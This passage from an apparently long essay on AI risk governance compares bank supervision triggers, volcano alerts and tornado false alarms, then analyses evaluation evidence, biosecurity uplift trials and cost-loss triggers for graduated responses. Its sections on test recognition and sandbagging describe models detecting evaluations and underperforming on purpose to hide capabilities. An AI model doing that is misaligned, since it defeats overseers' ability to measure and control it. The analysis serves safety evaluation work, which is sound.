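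An earlier trigger would have produced more false alarms, however. A regulator who acts when a bank has a 20% chance of failing this year will mostly be acting on banks that would have survived anyway. Closing a bank on those odds would be hard to justify, but an extra inspection or a limit on risky growth is much easier to defend.

Late triggers were only part of the problem, because regulators already had earlier signals. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. Regulators could act on these early signals but, unlike with the late trigger, were not required to. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or entered the process.

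GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers that did not depend on capital, and it reports that they considered this but never did it. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures the year before, but other signs were much worse. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) notes that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021 and Signature's by 134%, while the median for similar banks was 33%. Supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 and had generally communicated them as their policies required, but did not escalate them in time. Signature's regulator did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed.

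One reason may have been that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a concern to an enforcement action. Signature's regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), has since told examiners to consider escalating any concern that a bank has not corrected by the end of an examination cycle. Under that instruction, examiners would have had to consider escalating concerns at Signature from 2019, but GAO points out that they could have done so and still taken no action. Congress had not acted on the proposal for earlier triggers by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures in August 2026.

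Regulators told GAO that the compulsory part of the rule helps state officials close a failing bank when they are under heavy pressure to give it more time. The 90-day deadline also gives possible buyers time to examine the bank, which FDIC officials say leads to higher bids. A binding step can therefore be worth having even when its trigger comes late, as long as other steps are taken before it.

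### Volcanoes and the scoring of alerts

Many volcano observatories publish an alert level for residents and officials, a simple scale of how restless a volcano is and how likely it is to erupt. Scientists usually set the level, and civil authorities use it to help decide whether to close an area or evacuate people. Because these roles are separate, a scientist can respond to a weak signal by raising the level one step without ordering anyone out of their home. This advantage shrinks if everybody knows that a certain level means evacuation, because the scientist is then in effect making that decision too.

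In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) examined how well alert levels for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes reflected the unrest beforehand. They counted only 19% of the alerts as accurate, or 55% if every alert during unrest that ended without an eruption is considered appropriate.

The scoring decision makes a big difference, and it isn't obvious which score is fairer. Suppose magma rises under a volcano, the observatory raises the alert, and the magma then stalls. The scientists were right that the danger had increased, but a farmer who abandoned a harvest because of the alert may still call it a false alarm. The stricter score is better for estimating what people lose by acting on alerts, and the more generous one for judging whether the scientists read the volcano correctly.

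The study compared alerts with eruptions and did not look at casualties, so even a good score would not show that people were safer. A mismatch is not always a scientific error, because most alert levels are not explicit forecasts and observatories also weigh the social consequences when they decide whether to change one. Winson and colleagues found that accuracy had improved over time. To improve it further, they suggested installing moderately equipped monitoring networks at more volcanoes and using explicit probabilities more often during a crisis.

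### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A graduated response to weak signals will produce many false alarms. Even if most of them do little direct harm, the usual worry is that people will stop taking the warnings seriously. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three in four are false alarms and there are enough warnings to study statistically.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The study covered tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The effect was about as large as that of warning lead times,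 which suggests that forecasters could not save lives just by warning more readily. The study's main weakness is that it observed casualties and not behaviour, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that the analysis missed.

Surveys of behaviour have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what residents believed the rate to be. The result is therefore hard to explain as simple fatigue, because people are unlikely to tire of false alarms they haven't noticed. Residents may respond to experience without being able to report it accurately, or something else about those counties may explain the difference.

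In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they did. But people who say they take shelter may not do so at two in the morning. I would rely more on the casualty data to judge how large the harm could be, and more on the surveys to question its cause.

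Critics also say that regulators often restrict products over dangers that turn out not to exist. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms in environmental and health policy, and concluded that only four were false alarms. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

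Finding only four false alarms among the 88 cases on the critics' list is reassuring about that list, but it does not give a general false-alarm rate. Unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner had to use their own judgement in sorting the cases. Regulators who usually wait for strong evidence will also have few false alarms, but they will miss more real hazards. Acting earlier would probably produce more false alarms.

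A graduated response could have helped in 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu, fearing a pandemic that never came. The government could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. It would still have paid for an unnecessary vaccine, but it would not have exposed millions of people to the side effects.

### What carries over to AI

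The banking record is the most useful for AI because it shows two distinct mistakes that are easy to confuse. The first is to tie the strongest measures to a signal that arrives late, as bank capital does. Proof that a model has a dangerous capability may be similarly late, because the model may have been in use for months before the proof exists. The second mistake is to collect earlier signals but leave the response to discretion. An AI company that records a worrying test result and promises only to consider it is in much the same position as the examiners who had Signature Bank on their list of concerns.

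Banks, like AI companies, also have a stake in the result of the measurement. A bank can rearrange its business to keep its ratio above a threshold, whereas a volcano does not respond to an observatory's alert level. The bank's changes are useful only if they make it safer as well as improving the ratio. An AI developer could likewise make a model safer, or could just make it appear safer on the particular tests that trigger restrictions.

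Most of the statistics do not carry over to AI. GAO could estimate how much a rise in bad loans increases a bank's risk of failure because hundreds of banks had failed. AI developers have no base rate for catastrophes. For example, nobody knows what fraction of models with a virology score like o3's go on to help someone make a biological weapon. Lesser harms such as fraud and routine hacking happen often enough to count, but the frequency of small incidents may be a poor guide to the frequency of very large ones.

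Forecasters also issue many tornado warnings every year and soon learn which ones were wrong. A company releases only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last, so a lesson about one may not apply to the next. If a company restricts a model and no disaster follows, it can't easily tell whether the restriction worked or was never needed. The volcano studies have a similar problem, but scientists can at least see whether the volcano erupted, whatever the authorities did.

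Lead times are the hardest thing to transfer to AI. The financial indicators gave one to two years of warning, which is long enough to inspect a bank and demand changes. No comparable figure exists for the time between a precursor signal in an AI model and serious harm. That time may well differ between biology and hacking, and it could shrink as AI development speeds up. A company that copies the form of the banking rule would therefore have to choose its deadlines largely by judgement.

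The evidence on alarm fatigue applies only loosely to AI. Tornado warnings go to the general public, who must decide within minutes whether to shelter. Most early signals about AI models go to a small number of specialists and executives, who can ask how strong the evidence is and look up how earlier alarms turned out. They may be less prone to fatigue than the public, but they also have commercial reasons to welcome an excuse to ignore a warning. A company could make that excuse harder to use by recording, with each alarm, what it expects to find and by when. It could then count alarms that led to a cheap test and a negative result separately from those that delayed a product for no good reason.

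## How much a warning sign shows

A worrying test result is strong evidence that a model is dangerous only if a harmless model would probably not have produced it. A high score on a virology exam, for example, may be weak evidence that a model could guide someone through making a virus, because many models without that ability might score just as well. An evaluator can easily forget this and become alarmed by a high score because a dangerous model would get one.

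### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a model has a particular dangerous capability. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the capability, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) explains that a person's odds after seeing the evidence should equal their odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

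Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous (all figures in this example are invented). They start with an easy test, which 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones pass. They then give the models that passed a harder test, which 60% of the remaining dangerous models and 10% of the remaining harmless ones pass.

| Results so far | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
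|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fails the easy test | 10 | 360 | 3% |
| Passes the easy test | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Passes the easy test, fails the harder one | 36 | 486 | 7% |
| Passes both | 54 | 54 | 50% |

Passing the easy test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), so the probability barely moves. Failing it has a ratio of 0.25 (10% divided by 40%). An easy test can therefore rule out danger fairly well but provides little evidence of it. Passing the harder test has a ratio of 6, enough to raise the probability from 14% to 50%. Failing the harder test is less reassuring than failing the easy one, because 40% of dangerous models fail the harder test.

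Medical researchers distinguish rule-out tests from rule-in tests for the same reason. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) applies the distinction to software that reads mammograms and could clear some patients before a radiologist looks at their scans. When a disease is rare, the share of patients such software clears is roughly the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. In the example, the easy test clears 370 of the 1,000 models. If AI progressed until nearly every harmless model passed the test, it would clear almost none, and passing would be almost no evidence of danger.

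The figure of 50% assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, meaning that a harmless model that passes the easy test is no more likely than other harmless models to pass the harder one, and likewise for dangerous models. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) shows that ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied under this condition. If every model that passes the harder test also passes the easy one, then 60 dangerous and 90 harmless models pass both, and the probability that such a model is dangerous is 40%, the same as with the harder test alone. Real benchmarks may be closer to this case, since METR notes that many scores seem to correlate strongly even across different fields, so five alarming scores may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

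The starting probability matters as well. With the same two passes, someone who began at 1% ends at about 8%, and someone who began at 30% ends at about 79%. They can agree about the tests and still disagree about what to do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that expert estimates of biological risk can become more precise, but nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link many such estimates and express each as a range of probabilities. The ranges avoid false precision but still come largely from judgement. The likelihood ratio is probably most useful for making evaluators ask how often a harmless model would have done the same thing.

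### What different signals measure

Benchmark scores are usually the earliest signal, because a developer can run a fixed set of questions on every new model. A high score shows that a model knows certain things or can work them out under exam conditions, but it can also mean that the model saw the answers in its training data. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI gave its model a test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained but not yet made public. The answers were therefore unlikely to be in the training data, though 21 results make for a small test.

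Exam questions also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary data. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan complete DNA-cloning experiments, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6%. The failed plans typically seemed complete and well reasoned. Only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistakes, so a novice relying on such a plan would have been unlikely to notice them.

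A benchmark may also cover only the part of the task where the model is already good. Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of steps and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan, a 5% chance of getting the laboratory work right, and a 20% chance of carrying out the rest. The overall chance is 0.5%. Better planning alone can at most double this, to 1%. If a model made the planning perfect and also raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 25%, the overall chance would be 5%. Most existing tests concentrate on planning and some of the design work. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker may have several ways to complete some steps, so multiplying the chances along a single route understates the danger.

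In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. A success can prove that the model can give such help, which no exam score does. But an expert knows what to ask and can fill gaps that would stop a beginner. In an Amazon-led study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming alone can't establish whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public tools would. A failed attempt is even weaker evidence, because the testers may just not have found the right approach in the time they had.

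An uplift trial comes closer to answering the question because it has a comparison group, but it is slow and expensive. According to METR, the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money.

Trend forecasts are useful mainly for estimating lead time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam behind o3's alarming result, Anterola and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about 30% and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 52%. Experts score about 22%. Extending this trend could help estimate when a model will reach 70%, but it wouldn't show what people could do with such a model that they can't do now.

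Trends may be more useful for the automation of AI research, where the worry is the speed of progress itself. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This threshold doesn't depend on any particular story about how harm would occur, but it can't be met until the acceleration has lasted three months, by which time AI will have made more than a year's worth of ordinary progress.

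Incidents, in testing or in real use, can be the strongest warning signs. If a model has broken into a well-defended system unaided, that is clear evidence of a dangerous capability, because a harmless model could not have done it. If a person used the model to break in, investigators still have to find out whether that person would have succeeded without it. Incidents also give some evidence of what a model tends to do, whereas most capability tests measure only what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that completing a task in a test is, by itself, little evidence of when a model would attempt it.

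Counting incidents is harder than interpreting a single incident. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, and an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different places and costs, so they can't be compared to find the share of cybercrime that is reported, but official counts clearly miss a lot of it. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence of safety, because such attacks are so rare that there would probably have been none even if models had recently become dangerous.

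### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", much like Karnofsky's grey zone. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and those tests could no longer show whether the models were dangerous. The model in the example is in the same position if it has passed the easy test and there is no good harder test to give it.

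According to METR, companies could once rule out dangerous biology capabilities by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but this argument failed once models overtook the experts. Anterola and colleagues compared seven candidate measures of biological risk and found none that covers the whole chain of steps, still leaves room for models to improve and is trusted by the wider field. Hacking tests come closer to covering the whole chain, because evaluators can let a model attempt an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Biology has no safe equivalent, so uplift trials have to serve as the harder test.

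The early trials are mostly of historical interest. Neither a RAND Corporation study using models from summer 2023 nor OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found a statistically significant benefit. Later trials have been larger or more realistic, but rarely both.

The study by Hong and colleagues is still the most realistic large laboratory trial. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

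*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers only work at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a science or engineering background worked in separate groups, either with AI or without it. On three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

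Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group wrote plans without the model, then used it to revise them on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

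Two company efforts are less informative. Anterola and colleagues summarise Anthropic's own trials with experts, which scored written protocols against a preset threshold of twice the score without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical flu virus. The trial compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. That is a sensible test of whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but it can't show how large that danger is.

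| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI, and 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled analysis | Same | Completing a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
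| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology | Quality of written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic, as summarised by Anterola and colleagues | Experts | Scores for written protocols | 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.97 times with Opus 4.5 (no ranges given) |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Written plan, compared with Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

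*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study, which is a reason not to look for a consensus around 2 in these numbers.

The ranges are more informative than the headline results. The main result of the laboratory trial is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. AI users did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended regularly, the gap in success was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But this was one of several comparisons, and growing cells is only one step.

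Anthropic's results came very close to its threshold of 2. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that with samples this small, both the near-threshold results and the later drop may be noise.

The Amazon-led trial shows how much the choice of criterion matters. It found material uplift only for radiological weapons. It found none in biology, even though experts rated 19% of the biology plans written with AI as containing expert-level instruction, nearly double the 10% threshold for the researchers' secondary criterion. A rule that requires a large, significant improvement in two separate comparisons produces few false alarms, but it can easily miss a real but modest benefit.

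A reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published in November 2026, has also changed what the laboratory trial means. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. It concentrated on choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that requires no laboratory skill. Of the 60 AI users who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right pieces. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the laboratory bench could have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implies.

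People who chose the right DNA may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. The reanalysis still weakens the most reassuring explanation of the trial, that novices lacked skills no text can teach. Some of them had received bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

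In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters had expected AI to help a lot, with median forecasts that 27% of the trial's participants would finish the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. After they learned the actual results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

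That fall corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, which lowers the odds by the same factor that passing the easy test raised them. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios are rough because they compare group medians and concern outbreaks rather than the capability itself. But both shifts are small compared with the forecasters' initial disagreement, when the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

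### How tests miss abilities

Under-elicitation happens when testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how models that fail a task without tools often succeed once testers give them better prompts or software. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. It did worse in simulation than in a real laboratory, where all three attempts worked, probably because the people running the real experiment returned error messages to the model until its instructions ran. In simulation, the model did not always check its own work.

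Human participants also get less help from AI models than the models can give. In the computer-based trial, AI models working alone often beat novices who were using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the best way to ask for help. More use would not necessarily have helped, however, since participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

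Shah and colleagues observe that testers can always improve on their efforts, and they consider it an open question how much effort is appropriate. It would be cautious to do more than any likely attacker would, but they think this would probably waste effort that could improve safety elsewhere.

Under-elicitation weakens reassuring test results more than worrying ones. Suppose that poor prompting makes a third of the models that should have passed the easy test fail it. Now 60% of dangerous models pass, as do 40% of harmless ones. Dangerous models are still 1.5 times as likely to pass as harmless ones, so a pass is as strong a warning as before. But a model that fails now has a 7% chance of being dangerous, up from 3%.

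Models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on how reliably they rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so even this measurement suffers from under-elicitation.

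A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish test prompts from real ones to some extent, but this doesn't show whether the distinction affects their answers. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model was well behaved because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

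The main fear with capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. This could be worse than ordinary under-elicitation because it might affect only the dangerous models. If a third of the dangerous models that could pass the easy test deliberately failed it, 60% of all dangerous models would pass, the same share as among harmless models. The test would then be uninformative, and a model that failed would have the same 10% chance of being dangerous as before the test. Suspecting that a test doesn't work is a reason not to be reassured when a model fails it, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses, it does not prove that a hidden capability exists.

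Slower studies also become less reassuring as newer models replace the ones they tested. According to METR, companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for a new trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict anything, and relying on those tests in between. That makes sense if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

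### Safety margins

The usual correction for this is a safety margin, which means acting at a test result below the level that evaluators consider dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on a model's ability and keeping conservative margins. Suppose experts would consider a model dangerous at a score of 80. If better prompts and tools might add 10 points, and models gain about 5 points between rounds of testing, the developer should act at 65.

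A safety margin lowers the score at which a test raises an alarm, so each alarm is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. A developer with a wide margin should expect that most of the models that trigger the alarm don't have the dangerous capability.

It is hard to know how wide to make the margin, because the 10 points for better prompting are a guess about what attackers will discover later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its testing methods. The company had promised to avoid underestimating its models but had not shown that its testers' efforts would match those of likely attackers.

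Uplift trials offer a more principled starting point, because their statistical ranges show how far chance alone could have moved the result. If a policy drew its line at a doubling of success on a typical laboratory task, the best estimate from the 2025 trial, 1.42, would fall below the line, but the upper end of the range, 2.62, would be above it. A cautious developer would use the upper end, which would give it a reason to pay for larger trials, since these narrow the range. That margin still covers only chance, and not the better advice that newer models give. No margin on an exam score can help if the exam has little to do with success in the laboratory.

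## When a signal is strong enough to act on

A developer who thinks a model has a 14% chance of being dangerous still has to decide what to do. Weather forecasters have worked on this kind of problem for a century, because people have to grit roads and protect crops before they know whether it will freeze. Their method compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Applying it to several measures at once usually produces a graduated response.

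### The cost-loss rule

Suppose gritting the roads costs a road authority £10,000 and prevents £80,000 of damage if the night is icy. If the probability of ice is p, leaving the roads ungritted causes £80,000 × p of damage on average. The authority should grit when this is more than £10,000, which means when p is above 12.5%. In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

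Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström and collects estimates of real ratios, including 12.5% for winter gritting, 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards and 1–12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft. In all these cases, people should act before bad weather becomes likely.

Most precautions prevent only part of the loss. If a measure prevents a share r of the loss L, the probability above which it is worthwhile rises from C/L to C/(rL). If gritting prevented only half the damage, for example, it would be worthwhile above a probability of 25% instead of 12.5%.

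*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the rule on the condition that the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that ice forms on 10% of the nights given a 10% chance. Forecasters can check calibration against thousands of past nights, but AI developers mostly can't do a comparable check, which causes much of the dispute later in this section.

### How the rule produces a ladder

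Suppose a developer has three possible measures. Let L be 1,000 units, the average loss if the model is dangerous and the developer takes none of them. If one unit is $10 million, L is $10 billion. This average has to include cases in which nobody misuses the model, because tests can at best show whether it has a dangerous capability, not whether harm will follow. The figures are invented, and each measure's benefit is what it adds to the measures listed above it.

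| Measure | Cost | Further loss averted if the model is dangerous | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 4 | 400 (40%) | 4/400 = 1% |
| Access limits | 30 | 300 (30%) | 30/300 = 10% |
| Pause | 80 | 200 (20%) | 80/200 = 40% |

In the earlier example with two tests, a model that failed the easy test had about a 3% chance of being dangerous. The developer should monitor it closely and do nothing more. A model that passed the easy test had a 14% chance, which justifies access limits as well as close monitoring. A model that passed both tests had a 50% chance, which justifies a pause. Choosing the measures with the lowest sum of cost and expected remaining loss gives the same answers.

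| Probability of danger | No measures | Monitoring | Monitoring and access limits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | **22** | 43 | 117 |
| 14% | 140 | 88 | **76** | 128 |
| 50% | 500 | 304 | 184 | **164** |

The triggers are far apart because the measures avert very different amounts of loss for each unit spent. If the model is dangerous, monitoring averts 100 units, access limits avert 10 and a pause averts 2.5.

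The ladder also does better than taking every measure at the first hint or taking none until the evidence is strong. Across all 1,000 models in the example, after both tests, its average loss is about 49 units per model, counting both the measures and the harm. The average loss is about 91 if the developer uses all three measures on every model that passes the easy test, and about 64 if the developer does nothing until a model has passed both tests and then uses all three. A developer who waited for proof and never got it would lose an average of 100.

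A ladder of responses needs a probability, because a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" can settle only one trigger. Richardson shows this with forecasts of rain five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast was useless to anyone with a cost-loss ratio below about 0.2 or above about 0.6, while probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users. Similarly, an evaluator who reports only that a model is below the threshold for a pause does not help anyone decide whether to limit access.

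### Waiting for a better test

The rule treats each decision as final, but a developer can often learn more before committing. If the harder test is available immediately for the model with a 14% chance of being dangerous, about one in six such models will pass it and justify a pause, and the developer can return to monitoring alone for the rest. On average, this lowers the total from 76 to about 66, so the test is worth running if it adds less than about 10 units.

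A better test usually takes time. Suppose a decisive one will be ready in a month, and waiting for it gives up 20 of the 200 units of harm a pause would avert. Suppose also that a pause does its full 80 units of damage even if the developer soon calls it off, perhaps because customers have left for good. Compared with waiting, pausing now gains 20 units if the model is dangerous and loses 80 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, pausing now is better only when 20p > 80(1 − p). That means p must be above 80%, which is double the trigger when no better test is coming.

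If the developer can instead call off the pause after a month and lose only 10, the condition becomes 20p > 10(1 − p), and the trigger falls to 33%. So a drastic measure can make sense fairly early if it is easy to undo.

Some releases can't be undone either. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), other people can run it without the developer's monitoring or access limits, and a pause doesn't affect those copies. If the model is dangerous, publication gives up the chance to avert 900 units of loss by accepting a loss of 114, so the net loss is 786. If holding back the weights for a month until the decisive test causes a loss of 10, the delay is worthwhile when 786p > 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, or when p is above about 1.3%. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about a pause that causes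 large losses, and a much stronger reason for caution about publishing weights.

Waiting helps only if more evidence can reduce the uncertainty and there is time to collect it. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates this with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which left them seven years to take more measurements, and those measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 10% over the next decade, more observation will not do much to resolve it. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities is more like the asteroid case, because the model either can or can't guide a novice through a task, though testers may have trouble finding out which. Uncertainty about whether anybody will use the model for an attack is more like the nuclear war case.

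### Measures that take time to prepare

Lead time changes the triggers in two opposite ways. Suppose access limits take six months to build, and preparation uses 6 of their 30 units. The limits avert nothing until they are ready. If later evidence will show in time whether the model is dangerous, preparing brings a net benefit of 276 units if it is, which is the 300 averted minus the remaining 24. The developer should start preparing when the probability of danger reaches 6/276, or about 2%, long before it would be right to switch the limits on.

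Preparing too late raises the trigger for the limits themselves. If the limits arrive after half of the harm they could have prevented, they avert 150 units instead of 300, and the trigger rises from 10% to 20%. A developer can then have a good reason to do less simply because it prepared too late to prevent much harm. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, makes a related argument for building government capacity early, while warning that delay carries its own risks.

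In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) expect that forecasters will often need a higher trigger for an early warning than for one at the usual time, so that later evidence forces fewer retractions. Losing trust through false alarms also raises the trigger. If each unnecessary use of access limits did 20 units of damage to the developer's credibility, the trigger would rise from 10% to about 16%, and the model at 14% would get monitoring only. The studies of false alarms don't estimate this damage for AI, so a developer would have to guess.

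### Disagreement about the loss and the probability

Every trigger is inversely proportional to L. If L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the triggers fall to 0.1% for monitoring, 1% for access limits and 4% for a pause. If L is 100, monitoring is justified only at a probability of at least 10%, access limits only at certainty, and a pause never. People who agree on what the test results show can therefore disagree about what to do because they assume different values of L.

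The smaller figure is also roughly what a company would use if it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage. Its triggers would then be ten times too high for everyone else, and a better evaluation can't correct this because the triggers would be too high even if the company estimated the probability honestly.

Averages are also a questionable guide to a disaster that can happen only once. A road authority makes the gritting decision many times each winter, so its losses even out. Richardson notes that risk-averse people will act at lower probabilities than the simple ratio suggests, and Stephenson has extended the model to the variance of losses as well as their average. This is a reason to set triggers somewhat lower for a catastrophe, though it doesn't indicate how much lower.

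The ladder sometimes makes disagreement about p less damaging. If one executive puts the probability at 3% and another at 30%, they can agree to monitor the model and not to pause, and only need to argue about access limits. The ladder helps less when the gap is wider. Two people at 8% and 79%, as in the earlier example, would agree only on monitoring.

### When a single threshold is better

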